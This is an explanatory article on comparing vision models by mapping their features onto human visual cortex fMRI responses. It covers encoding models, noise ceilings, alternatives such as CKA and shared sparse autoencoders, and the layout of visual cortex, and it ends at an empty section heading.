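# Using human visual cortex as a common reference for comparing vision models

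## Vision models, their internal features, and how brain responses to images are measured

Vision models are neural networks that turn an image into internal numbers and use them for a visual task, such as naming the main object or tracing its outline. Two models can hold much the same information about an image, but their internal numbers may not correspond, which makes it hard to say how the models differ. One proposal is to use human visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, as a common reference. Researchers scan people's brains while they view thousands of images, then fit a formula that predicts the measured responses from a model's internal numbers. Repeating this for several models describes each of them in the same terms, as predicted responses of named regions of cortex. Using the brain as a reference in this way does not require the much stronger claim that the models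 work the way brains do.

### Layers, channels and tokens

A network processes an image in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by learned weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function. In a convolutional network, the older standard design, a layer's output is a grid of image locations with a fixed set of numbers, called channels, at each one. Each channel comes from one small filter that the network slides across the whole image, so a channel might have high values wherever there is a vertical edge or, in a later layer, something like fur. "Features" is the general word for numbers taken from a layer.

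A vision transformer, the design behind most recent models, first cuts the image into squares. The common version ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Each square becomes a vector of 768 numbers, called its patch token. The tokens then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step adds to every token a weighted mix of information from the other tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. By the late layers, a patch token contains a lot of information about its surroundings as well as its own square. Most vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any square. It starts out the same for every image, and attention adds information from the patches until it becomes a summary of the whole image. A transformer's "channel 12" is the twelfth of the 768 numbers in each token.

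A researcher who wants the features of layer 8 has to choose which tokens to use and whether to average them. The class token and the average of the patch tokens each give 768 numbers. Keeping every patch token separate gives 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers and preserves information about where things are in the image.

Five kinds of model come up again and again in this field, and they differ mainly in what their training rewards:

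- An ImageNet classifier learns to pick the right one of 1,000 labels for each of about 1.3 million photographs.
- CLIP, from OpenAI, learns to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, and to give mismatched images and captions dissimilar ones (a contrastive objective).
- DINOv2, from Meta, uses no labels or text: one copy of the network learns to match the output of a second, slowly updated copy that receives different crops of the same image, and patches hidden from the first.
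- MAE, short for masked autoencoder and also from Meta, receives about a quarter of an image's patches and learns to fill in the pixels of the rest.
- SAM, Meta's Segment Anything Model, receives an image plus a prompt such as a point or a box, and learns to output the outline of the object there. Its image encoder has no class token.

### Why channel 12 means nothing across networks

The order of a network's channels is arbitrary because training starts from random weights and the objective doesn't determine which channel learns which feature. Swapping channels 12 and 40 of a trained network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. So channel 12 of one network may respond to fur while channel 12 of another responds to horizontal edges, or to nothing that has a name. Reordering the channels would not generally make them match, because the second network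 may represent fur across thirty channels, and it may have 1,024 channels where the first has 768.

Two networks with different features can still be alike in a deeper sense. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review spanning cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, cites work in which a different random start is enough to change a model's features. It also reports that deep networks tend to end up highly similar unless someone trains them to be diverse. Their different coordinates hide what the networks share, but a linear regression from one set of features to the other will often recover much of it. The review notes that neuroscientists use essentially the same regression to relate features to brain activity.

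### From blood flow to one number per image

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, the body sends them more oxygen-rich blood than they use up. This changes the blood's magnetic properties, which the scanner detects. The signal peaks roughly five seconds after an image appears and takes about ten more to settle, whereas the neurons respond within a fraction of a second. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records one signal for each. At the 1.8 mm resolution common in this work, a voxel is just under 6 cubic millimetres and combines the activity of roughly a hundred thousand neurons or more. Researchers usually group voxels into regions of interest (ROIs), which are named patches of cortex such as V1 or the fusiform face area.

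Much of the work on models and visual cortex uses the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), described in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset* (Allen, Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2022). The team chose eight people from fourteen candidates for the quality of their data and scanned them at 7 tesla, a stronger magnetic field than the 1.5 or 3 tesla of an ordinary hospital scanner. They planned to show each person 10,000 colour photographs, three times each, in 40 sessions over a year. Of these photographs, 9,000 were unique to that person and 1,000 were shared by all eight. The participants kept their eyes on a central dot and reported for every picture whether they had seen it before. Four people finished, and the other four stopped after 30 to 32 sessions because of summer absences and because the scanner was about to go out of service. The dataset therefore covers 70,566 different images instead of the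 planned 73,000, and the shared set shrank too. For *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) needed images that all eight people had viewed repeatedly, and used 515.

A trial in NSD lasts four seconds, three with the image and one without, which is much faster than the blood signal. At any moment a voxel's signal is a blend of responses to the last several pictures. Allen and colleagues separate them with a linear model of the signal over time:

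signal(t) = β₁h(t − t₁) + β₂h(t − t₂) + … + noise

Here tᵢ is the time trial i began, h is the typical rise and fall of the blood signal after a brief event, and βᵢ is the size of the rise that trial i contributed. In later papers, a voxel's "response" to an image means this β.

Estimating a voxel's response to each trial takes care because the noise is large and responses to neighbouring trials overlap. The simplest version of the NSD estimates assumes the same curve h everywhere. A better version picks the best-fitting curve for each voxel from a library. The third version, which suits most uses, also removes fluctuations that the data show to be unrelated to the images and shrinks unstable estimates towards zero. Each step made the responses markedly more repeatable. Researchers then usually average a voxel's responses over the three showings of an image. The result for each person is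 a table with a row per image and a column per voxel.

LAION-fMRI, presented in May 2026, has fewer people and more repeats. In the Vision Sciences Society's *Scene Perception* (2026), a set of conference abstracts, Josefine Zerbe and colleagues report that five people viewed 25,844 images over 165 sessions, again at 7 tesla and 1.8 mm, with 4 to 12 showings per image. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, give 25,052 images for the same dataset. The totals differ in the number of images that all five people saw. Zerbe and colleagues count 2,284, while KartikP (2026), in *LAION-fMRI benchmark*, a code contribution to the model-testing project Brain-Score, counts 1,492. On either count, each person also saw 4,712 images that nobody else did. Most of the images are photographs from the web,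 and a smaller part consists of abstract shapes, visual illusions and the team's own photographs. The team wanted more variety because, as it argues in the Vision Sciences Society's *re:vision* (2026), older image sets may cover too little of what people see.

### The encoding model

An encoding model is a fitted function that predicts a voxel's responses from a network's features. It is nearly always linear:

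y = Xw + b

X is a table with one row per image and one column per feature. The list y holds one voxel's responses to the same images, w holds one weight per feature, and b is a constant. In the tutorial *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) fit a separate model for every voxel, so ten thousand voxels get ten thousand lists of weights over the same X. They write that if the prediction works, one may conclude that some of the information in the features is also present in that part of the brain. The conclusion is limited to some of the information because a good prediction can rest on a small share of the features. A good prediction also doesn't show how the brain arrives at its response.

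The trouble with fitting w is that there are often more features than images. With 150,528 features and 9,000 images, endlessly many choices of w reproduce the fitted responses perfectly, noise included, and most of them do badly on a new picture. Ridge regression deals with this by charging for large weights. It picks the w and b that minimise

‖y − Xw − b‖² + λ‖w‖²

where the first term is the squared prediction error, the second is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the price. At λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows the weights shrink towards zero, and the prediction slides towards the voxel's average response. With a single feature and centred data the solution is w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ), so if Σxy = 20 and Σx² = 10, the weight is 2 without a penalty and 1 at λ = 10.

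The best λ varies from voxel to voxel because some voxels are noisier than others, so *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* sets it separately for each voxel. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. For example, *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* split the fitting images into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and checked it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for checking. For each voxel, it kept the λ with the best average score and refitted the model on all ten parts. It then tested the model on a separate set of images that had not been used to fit it or choose λ.

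That last set makes a prediction score useful. *LaVCa* (2025), which generates captions for voxels, follows a common procedure for NSD. It uses data from the four people who finished all their sessions, fits on up to 9,000 images per person and holds out 1,000 for testing. On LAION-fMRI, Mehta and colleagues fit on the images unique to each person and score on images shared across people.

Films do not divide into trials, so they need a variant of the trial-based method. *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* predicts the raw signal over time and includes five delayed copies of every feature in the regression, so that fitting it also estimates the lag of the blood response.

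### Scores and their ceiling

Two scores are commonly used to compare predicted and measured responses. R², the share of variance explained, is one minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the responses from their mean. If a voxel's responses to four test images are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the predictions are 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5, the two sums are 0.5 and 5, and R² is 0.9. The other score is the correlation r between predicted and measured responses, which is 0.99 in this example. Correlation is unaffected by errors of scale, so if all four predictions were doubled, r would stay at 0.99, while R² would fall to −4.2, far below the 0 that comes from predicting the mean every time.

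Real scores are much lower. On NSD, Mehta and colleagues used the features of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, and got an average correlation of 0.391 in ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain. The best of seven classical sets of hand-designed features reached 0.256.

Part of the shortfall is noise that no model could predict. The noise ceiling is the best score open to any model, given how much a voxel's responses vary between repeats of the same image. For R² it is

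S / (S + N/m)

with S the variance of the voxel's true responses across images, N the variance of the noise on a single trial, and m the number of repeats in the average. Allen and colleagues put the typical ceiling in NSD's visual cortex at 36% of variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.60. A model with an R² of 0.18 in such a voxel has therefore captured half of what there was to capture. The number of repeats makes a large difference. By the same formula, this voxel would have a ceiling of about 16% after one showing and 69% after twelve.

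Raw scores from different voxels are therefore hard to compare. Allen and colleagues trained a network on the brain data itself and found that its accuracy across voxels closely followed the noise ceiling, which suggests that the voxels it predicted badly were mostly the noisy ones. A model that scores 0.5 in one region and 0.3 in another may be equally good in both. Many papers divide scores by the noise ceiling for this reason, though the ratio is unstable when the ceiling is very small.

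### Comparing without a fit

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without regression or matching channels to voxels. For each system, researchers measure how differently it responds to every pair of images and put these distances in a table called the representational dissimilarity matrix. They then correlate the two tables. Suppose a network gives two faces a distance of 0.2 and puts a house at 0.9 and 0.8 from them, while a brain region gives 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 for the same pairs. The correlation is 0.99. With NSD's 515 common images, each table has 132,355 pairs. Allen and colleagues used RSA to compare brain regions with the category labels that come with the photographs, and found more category structure in ventral temporal cortex than in early visual areas.

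RSA needs no weights or penalty, and it works for systems of any size. It yields a single number that measures how closely two systems agree about which images are alike, but it provides no way to carry a feature from one system into the other. Muttenthaler and colleagues distinguish measuring the similarity of two systems from bridging them, which means bringing their features into one shared space. An encoding model is a bridge because it takes any network's features for an image and predicts the response of every voxel.

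## Why use the brain as a common reference for comparing models

A given channel number refers to a different feature in every network. But if researchers fit an encoding model for each network using the same voxels and images, the predictions all have the same axes, because each voxel is the same patch of cortex whichever network the prediction comes from.

A brain-based reference space is a space whose axes are brain responses, or quantities fitted to brain responses, and into which researchers map several models by the same procedure. If model m has features φₘ(x) for an image x, its coordinates for that image are

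ŷₘ(x) = Wₘᵀφₘ(x) + bₘ

where Wₘ has one column of weights per voxel. The weights Wₘ and constants bₘ differ from model to model, while the voxels and their measured responses stay the same. Because the coordinates are predictions, the space also has a place for images that nobody has viewed in a scanner.

### An example with edges and faces

Suppose images differ only in their edge content e and their face content f. Model A stores the pair (e + f, e − f) and model B stores (f, e), so both models hold the same information.

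| Image | Model A | Model B | Either model, mapped to (edge voxel, face voxel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges only (e = 1, f = 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Face only (e = 0, f = 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

A common way to compare two lists of numbers is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between A's numbers for the edge image and B's numbers for the same image is 0.71, but so is the cosine between A's numbers for the edge image and B's numbers for the face image. We therefore can't tell from the raw cosines which of B's lists describes the same image as A's.

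Now suppose a person has two voxels, one that responds to e and one that responds to f. A regression from model A's features predicts the edge voxel as half the sum of A's two numbers and the face voxel as half their difference. A regression from model B's features swaps B's two numbers. After mapping, the cosine is 1 when both models receive the same image and 0 when one receives edges and the other a face.

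In *AlignedCut*, Yang, Gee and Shi (2024) found that CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE features for the same images were nearly at right angles until mapped into a brain-based space.

The cosines in such a space also depend on which voxels it includes. In the example above, an image with both edges and a face has a cosine of 0.71 with the edge image. With nine edge voxels and one face voxel, the cosine would be 0.95, though neither model has changed.

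### Describing models and grading them

Researchers more often use encoding models to grade networks by how brain-like they are. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes one such benchmark, Brain-Score, which tests how well a network's features predict recordings from monkeys' V4 and inferior temporal cortex, two later stages of visual processing. It also scores how well the network matches people's choices when they name objects, and how well it predicts when the object's category becomes readable from the monkey's brain activity. Networks are ranked by the average of the four scores. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) ranks seven multimodal models by their average correlation with responses in 1,000 patches of human cortex. Separate fits for four participants gave almost the same order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.96.

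A reference space uses the same regressions to describe models rather than rank them. Suppose one model scores 0.6 in an edge region and 0.2 in a face region, and another has the reverse scores. Both average 0.4, so they would tie in a ranking despite having opposite strengths. Ranking models also means treating a closer match to the brain as better, which isn't necessary when describing them. A model built to analyze satellite images may not need to represent faces, in which case a low score in a face region isn't a flaw.

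The same benchmark can serve both purposes, depending on how researchers use the scores. Brain-Score now also has separate scores for V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex, which *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses alongside the overall ones. These four scores already give a short profile of a network. Yang and colleagues note that neuroscientists have mostly used networks to explain the brain, while their own work uses the brain to explain networks. *SAEs-BrainMap* also does this, using responses from the ventral visual pathway to work out what individual features of a network represent.

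Whole models can also be points in a reference space. Neural Taskonomy took this approach with networks trained on different visual tasks, and *Neural Functional Alignment Space* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does so more explicitly. It condenses a model's layers into one vector per stimulus, fits an encoding model for each of 200 cortical regions, and uses the squared correlation between predicted and measured responses as the model's coordinate for that region. Among 45 vision, audio and language models, the mean cosine distance between models' coordinates was 0.060 for models of different kinds and 0.0004 for models of the same kind. However, the brain responses came from three datasets with different people and stimuli, so the gap between kinds may partly reflect differences between the datasets. Speech and vision models are also fairly easy to tell apart without brain data.

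Neither use requires a model's raw features to resemble human representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite an experiment on people's judgements of image similarity. Most vision models matched these judgements poorly without adjustment, but a fitted linear transformation could narrow the gap. Because some of the agreement comes from the fitting, a model can have a clear position in the reference space without being very brain-like.

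### Four premises

The argument for using visual cortex as the reference has four premises, and each could turn out to be false.

1. *It is possible to show the same images to people and to every model.* The regression needs this because each row of features must belong to the same picture as the response next to it. The premise fails for a model whose natural input isn't a still photograph, such as one trained on video or medical scans. It would also fail in practice if the image set were too narrow. Two models might agree on every holiday photograph and differ on line drawings. If adding new kinds of images changed which models were close together, their positions would depend on the image set as much as on the models.

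2. *A simple map is enough to predict the responses from each model's features.* With a very flexible map, the regression could work out for itself from raw pixels whether there is a face, and every model would land in the same place. The premise would be in trouble if linear maps predicted badly from models that clearly contained the information, or if features from an untrained network predicted as well as those from a trained one. Equal scores could also hide a difference. Nakamura and colleagues check which dimensions of a region's response a model recovers, using other people's brains as the standard of what is recoverable. If two models with the same score recovered different dimensions, a profile made only of scores would wrongly put them together, although their predicted responses would still differ.

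3. *The axes have known functions.* Yang and colleagues list the fusiform face area as selective for faces, the extrastriate body area for bodies and the parahippocampal place area for scenes. A high predicted response in the fusiform face area is then supposed to mean that the model has found something face-like. Pictures without faces that drove the region as strongly as faces do would count against this reading. So would a model that predicted the region's responses from something that merely accompanies faces in photographs, such as skin texture. Faces drawn in outline would expose such a model, because its predicted response should collapse while the person's remains.

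4. *The axes are stable between people.* The test is to refit every model on a second person's responses. If A and B were close together in one person's space and far apart in another's, the comparison would be partly about the volunteer. A stable ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average over the whole cortex can stay the same while individual regions change places. *AlignedCut* uses one of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, so its results depend on this premise without testing it.

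Shared images and a simple mapping are enough to align models with one another. The known functions of visual cortex make the result interpretable, and their consistency across people means the result isn't specific to one person's cortex.

### Comparing models without a brain

There are several ways to compare networks without scanning anyone. The simplest is a similarity score. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is among the most widely used, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). Let X and Y be the two models' features for the same images, with one row per image and each column centred on zero. The linear version is

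CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when the two models' features vary together across images. It ignores any rotation of the features and any scaling that is the same for all of them. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that it is equivalent to a version of RSA under certain conditions.

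Models A and B from the example have a CKA of 1 because A's features are a rotated and enlarged copy of B's, so CKA correctly identifies the match without any voxels. But a third model that stores (3e, f) has a CKA of only 0.78 with B if e and f vary independently and by the same amount, even though a regression could convert either model's features into the other's perfectly. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out that CKA changes under linear maps that stretch some directions more than others. Whether it should is debatable, since a feature that varies three times as much may matter more inside the model.

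A CKA score doesn't show what two models have in common. Two models that score 0.78 might represent faces similarly and edges differently, or the reverse. CKA also compares only one pair at a time. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, and a fifty-first adds fifty more, whereas a fixed reference needs only one fit per model. Yan and colleagues likewise argue for comparing every model with the brain instead of with the other models.

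Matching individual units gives more detail. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for units in different vision networks that respond to the same parts of the same images. They generated 1,600 images and mapped every unit's activity over each one. They then correlated the maps between networks and kept a pair of units only if each was among the five most correlated with the other. Across eight networks, including image generators as well as classifiers, they typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as contours, skin tone or an animal's nose. The concepts have no labels, so a person has to identify them from example images. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) finds Rosetta Neurons in language models as well as vision models, at several sizes, and also uses a language model to describe the language units.

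Matching units works only if the networks divide information among their units in the same way, and models A and B do not. Model A's unit e + f correlates equally with model B's units e and f, at 0.71, so it has no single match. Yang and colleagues criticize Rosetta Neurons on these grounds, because a feature that is one channel in one network may be a combination of several in another.

Universal sparse autoencoders allow for such combinations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder takes a network's feature vector and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept. In the universal version, by Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, all the networks share one list of concepts, but each has its own encoder and its own dictionary. For network i with features A⁽ⁱ⁾, the encoder computes

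Z = TopK(W⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾))

where TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. The dictionary D⁽ʲ⁾ of any network j then turns the shared code Z back into that network's features, as ZD⁽ʲ⁾. At each training step, the program picks one network at random, encodes its features, and adds up the errors in reconstructing the features of all the networks. Concept 300 therefore has to be useful for every network if it is to reduce the total error by much.

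Thasarathan and colleagues trained a shared dictionary of 6,144 concepts on the last layers of DINOv2, an ImageNet classifier, and SigLIP, which learns from images and captions much as CLIP does. More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three networks, and another large group was active more often in two of the three. Concepts can be active equally often without being active on the same image patches, so the team also measured how often they were active together. When a concept was active in DINOv2, it was active in all three networks about 27% of the time, compared with 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the classifier. A few concepts belonged mostly to one network, including geometric features in DINOv2 and features for text in images in SigLIP.

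The shared dictionary is the most serious competitor to a brain-based space for comparing models. The shared code is trained to reconstruct each network's own features, which discourages throwing away information that no voxel tracks. But the axes depend on which networks were included in the training. In a comparison between the shared dictionary and dictionaries trained on each network alone, only 23% to 38% of the concepts had a close match. The axes also have no names, so someone again has to look at the images that activate each concept. The more recent *SPARC* learns a single sparse space for networks such as DINO and CLIP, on the grounds that separately trained autoencoders produce incompatible concepts.

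### Does the target have to be a brain?

The arithmetic in the edge-and-face example does not require a brain. If the target were model B's own two features instead of two voxels, the regression would convert A's numbers into B's and the cosines would again be 1 and 0. Any target will work if it is rich enough to cover what the models represent and every model can predict it. A third network has practical advantages over a brain because it has no measurement noise and can process a million images in less time than one participant needs for a few thousand.

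A third network's channels are as meaningless as those of the models being compared, but CLIP largely avoids this problem because its image features share a space with text. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) uses a single linear layer to convert another vision model's features for an image into CLIP's features for the same image. CLIP's text encoder then provides the direction for a phrase such as "red food", and researchers can see which images the other model places closest to it. The map is linear because a more complicated one might change the meaning of the features, which is also the reason for using a simple map to the brain. The paper also reverses the process, turning the vectors that three ImageNet classifiers use for their classes into captions. People judged that the captions described the right class in over 92% of cases.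 *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to explain a classifier's individual decisions.

Language models have no equivalent of CLIP, so Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, built a reference for them. They took a sparse autoencoder for one language model, with tens of thousands of automatically labelled features, and aligned other language models to it. A rotation was enough to find, for example, features related to chess in several versions of Llama. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe work that translates between two models without any training, by representing each image by its similarities to other images.

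Models can be aligned without the brain, and there are other ways to get named axes. Yang and colleagues say they chose the brain because its responses cover every level of visual meaning and because knowledge about brain regions makes the result interpretable. The first reason seems weak, because the layers of a good vision network also run from edges to objects. The second is stronger, but it needs to be more specific now that CLIP can label features with any English phrase.

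One advantage of the brain's labels is that they come from experiments on people. Neuroscientists worked out what the fusiform face area responds to, for example, before any of these models existed. CLIP's labels come from a network similar to those it describes, trained on captions from the web. If CLIP fails to distinguish two things, the models described through it will appear to have the same fault. CLIP is also less suitable as a reference when it is one of the models being compared. And captions are a poor source of names for the early and middle stages of vision, where much of the processing concerns contours and textures that people rarely write about.

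The other advantage of a brain-based space is that a model's position in it relates the model to what happens when a person looks at the same picture. CLIP can do this only indirectly. Human judgements can also link models to human vision. In the odd-one-out task, a person or a model picks the image that fits least well with the others, and the choices show which images they treat as similar. Google DeepMind (2025) used human judgements to study how vision models organise images differently from people, and reported that making this organisation more human-like made the models more robust and better at generalising. Judgements are cheaper to collect than brain scans, but they record only the outcome of seeing, whereas scans also show how separate brain regions respond along the way.

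CLIP currently looks like the better tool for aligning two networks and describing in words what they share. Brain data are worth the expense and noise when the question is how models differ in relation to human vision. A useful control would be to map the same models to the brain, to CLIP and to a random mixture of a third network's features, and see whether the distances between the models change. If the distances barely changed, almost any target could have produced the comparison, and the brain would only be adding labels to it.

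### Why safety researchers care about shared concepts

People who want to check what an AI system is doing have to describe its internal features in terms they understand. This is easier if the system divides up the world roughly as they do. A vision model that has a feature for "pedestrian" is easier to inspect than one that reaches the same decisions through a mixture of textures that people have no name for.

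*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) sorts the possible uses of neuroscience by the safety problem they address. Robustness means coping with unexpected inputs, where human perception is still a good model to imitate. Specification means getting a system to do what people intend, and the paper proposes fine-tuning on brain data partly for this purpose. Assurance means verifying that a system works as intended, which includes interpretability. A brain-based reference space belongs under assurance because it describes models without changing them.

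Shared concepts alone would not make a system safe. Mineault and colleagues warn against copying the brain wholesale, since people are also biased and violent, and recommend selecting particular properties to copy. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that closer agreement between internal features doesn't always lead to closer agreement in behaviour.

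## What is known about the layout of human visual cortex, and what a region's name tells us

Visual cortex begins at the back of the brain and extends forward along its underside and outer sides. Researchers identify the areas V1 to V4 by their maps of the visual field, whereas a name such as "fusiform face area" indicates which pictures produced the largest responses in a particular comparison. What we can conclude from a vision model's high score in the fusiform face area depends on how much we can infer from that name.

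### V1 to V4 and their maps

Most signals from the eyes enter the cortex at V1, at the very back of the brain, and V2, V3 and V4 lie beyond it. Each area contains a map in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and each hemisphere covers the opposite half of the scene. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the scene where a stimulus can affect its activity. An fMRI voxel combines many neurons, so researchers estimate its population receptive field, the part of the scene where a stimulus raises their pooled response. Three numbers describe this field: its distance and direction from the point of gaze, and its size.

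Retinotopic mapping is the standard way to find the maps. A person looks at a central dot while a patterned bar or wedge moves across the screen, and the timing of a voxel's response shows where its receptive field is. Across the cortex, the receptive field's angle around the dot changes smoothly, then starts to change back at the border between one area and the next, so researchers can tell where V1 stops and V2 starts. The method doesn't depend on assumptions about what an area is for, so these borders are among the least disputed landmarks in visual cortex.

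Responses to ordinary photographs are also enough to recover the maps. *Characterizing the Ventral Visual Stream with Response-Optimized Neural Encoding Models* (Khosla, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on the responses of four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) to about 35,000 photographs. For each voxel, the network learned a mask for where in the picture the voxel responds and a separate set of weights for which features it responds to. The training data didn't include the voxels' positions in the brain, but the centres of the masks closely matched the receptive fields from a separate mapping scan that used artificial patterns.

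Receptive fields get larger from V1 to V4, and the patterns that produce the strongest responses become more complex. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) summarises the usual account, in which V1 responds most strongly to small edges at a particular angle, V2 and V3 to contours and textures, and V4 to curves, fragments of shape and patches of colour. The networks that Khosla and colleagues trained on brain responses showed a similar progression, from striped patches in V1 to angles and curves in V2 and concentric shapes in V4. It is less certain that the four areas form a strict sequence.

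NSD covers only part of these maps. Its photographs were 8.4 degrees wide, slightly less than a fist at arm's length, and people looked at the centre, so the images extended only 4.2 degrees to either side of the point of gaze. Voxels with receptive fields well beyond that can contribute little to a comparison based on NSD.

### Regions found with a localiser

Regions further forward respond much more to some kinds of picture than to others. Researchers find them with a localiser, a short separate scan that compares responses to a few categories. The NSD localiser showed greyscale pictures of faces, bodies, places, written characters and objects over six runs, in blocks of eight pictures from one category. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, by van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs, counts a voxel as face-selective if comparing faces with all the other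 categories gives t > 2, where t is the difference between the average responses divided by the uncertainty in that difference.

The best-known example is the fusiform face area (FFA). In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned people while they viewed faces and common objects. In 12 of 15 people, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active for faces than for objects. *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing* notes that about half of them had the patch only in the right hemisphere.

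| Region | Position | Larger responses to |
|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area (OFA) | Underside and side, near the back | Faces |
| Fusiform face area (FFA) | Underside, on the fusiform gyrus | Faces |
| Extrastriate body area (EBA) | Outer side | Bodies and body parts |
| Fusiform body area (FBA) | Underside, partly overlapping the FFA | Bodies |
| Parahippocampal place area (PPA) | Underside, towards the midline | Scenes and buildings |
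| Occipital place area (OPA) | Outer side, near the back | Scenes |
| Retrosplenial cortex (RSC) | Inner surface, between the hemispheres | Scenes |
| Visual word form area (VWFA) | Underside, mainly in the left hemisphere | Written words |

Several of these names cover more than one patch. *The position of visual word forms in the anatomical and representational space* compares seven categories, including hands, numbers and an invented script, and marks up to three separate patches each for words, faces and hands. The word and body regions also overlap with face-selective cortex, so a voxel in the VWFA may respond to faces too.

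A localiser shows which of the tested categories produces the largest response in a region, but not how the region responds to other kinds of pictures.

### Food, which wasn't on the list

Another approach is to look for regularities in the responses to thousands of varied photographs, and only then to ask what the photographs have in common. One common tool is non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of responses X (a row per image, a column per voxel) as a product of two smaller tables:

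X ≈ WH

W gives the strength of each component in each image, and H gives the weight of each component in each voxel. If an image has 2 units of a face component and 1 unit of a food component, and their weights in a voxel are 1 and 3, the predicted response is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. No entry in W or H can be negative, so components cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret.

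Data-driven studies of this general kind revealed selectivity for food. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, identified two food-selective regions on the underside of the brain, and the result held across all eight NSD participants.

The label "food" is disputed. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, point out that the food responses lie on both sides of face-selective cortex, in areas where other studies find responses to tools. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* argues that these areas respond to food as something to pick up and use. It also notes that the NSD studies reported no tool region, even though the images include scissors and utensils. *Finding Shared Decodable Concepts and their Negations in the Brain* raises a third possibility,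 because it finds two clusters of food images, one driven by colour and the other by shape. The responses to food are well established, but the labels "food", "graspable object" and "food-like colours" would predict different responses to a plastic orange or a bowl of soup.

### Gradients and pathways

The named regions lie within broader gradients. On the underside of the brain, the outer part tends to respond more to people and animals, and the part nearer the midline more to inanimate things. A related gradient follows the real-world size of objects. Photographs of large things such as sofas tend to produce stronger responses near the PPA, and photographs of hand-sized things further out, even when the pictures are the same size on the screen.

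Animals and tools also differ in shape and texture, which could explain part of the animacy gradient. He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, tested this with round and elongated examples of both categories. They matched the animals and tools on gist statistics, which summarise a picture's overall visual structure, and filtered the pictures to keep either coarse or fine detail. Category-selective responses were still robust. Matching one set of statistics can't rule out every visual difference, but the result makes it less likely that shape and texture alone explain the category selectivity.

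At the largest scale, neuroscientists describe visual cortex in terms of pathways. The ventral pathway runs along the underside of the brain and contributes to recognising things. The dorsal pathway runs upwards towards the parietal lobe and contributes to locating things and acting on them. Much of the evidence comes from people with brain damage. After carbon monoxide poisoning, a patient known as D.F. could no longer recognise shapes. In a 1991 study by Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues, she couldn't turn a card to match the angle of a slot but could post the card through it accurately.

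The proposed third pathway runs along the outer side of the brain to the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe. It is thought to process social information, especially from moving faces and bodies. An earlier account by James Haxby and colleagues assigned gaze, expression and lip movements to this groove, and the structure of the face to the FFA. *Predicting Performances on Processing and Memorizing East Asian Faces from Brain Activities* treats the FFA, the OFA and the rear part of the groove as the core of a face network. Still photographs are a poor test of the dorsal and third pathways, so most comparisons of image models concern the ventral pathway.

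### Stimulation and lesions

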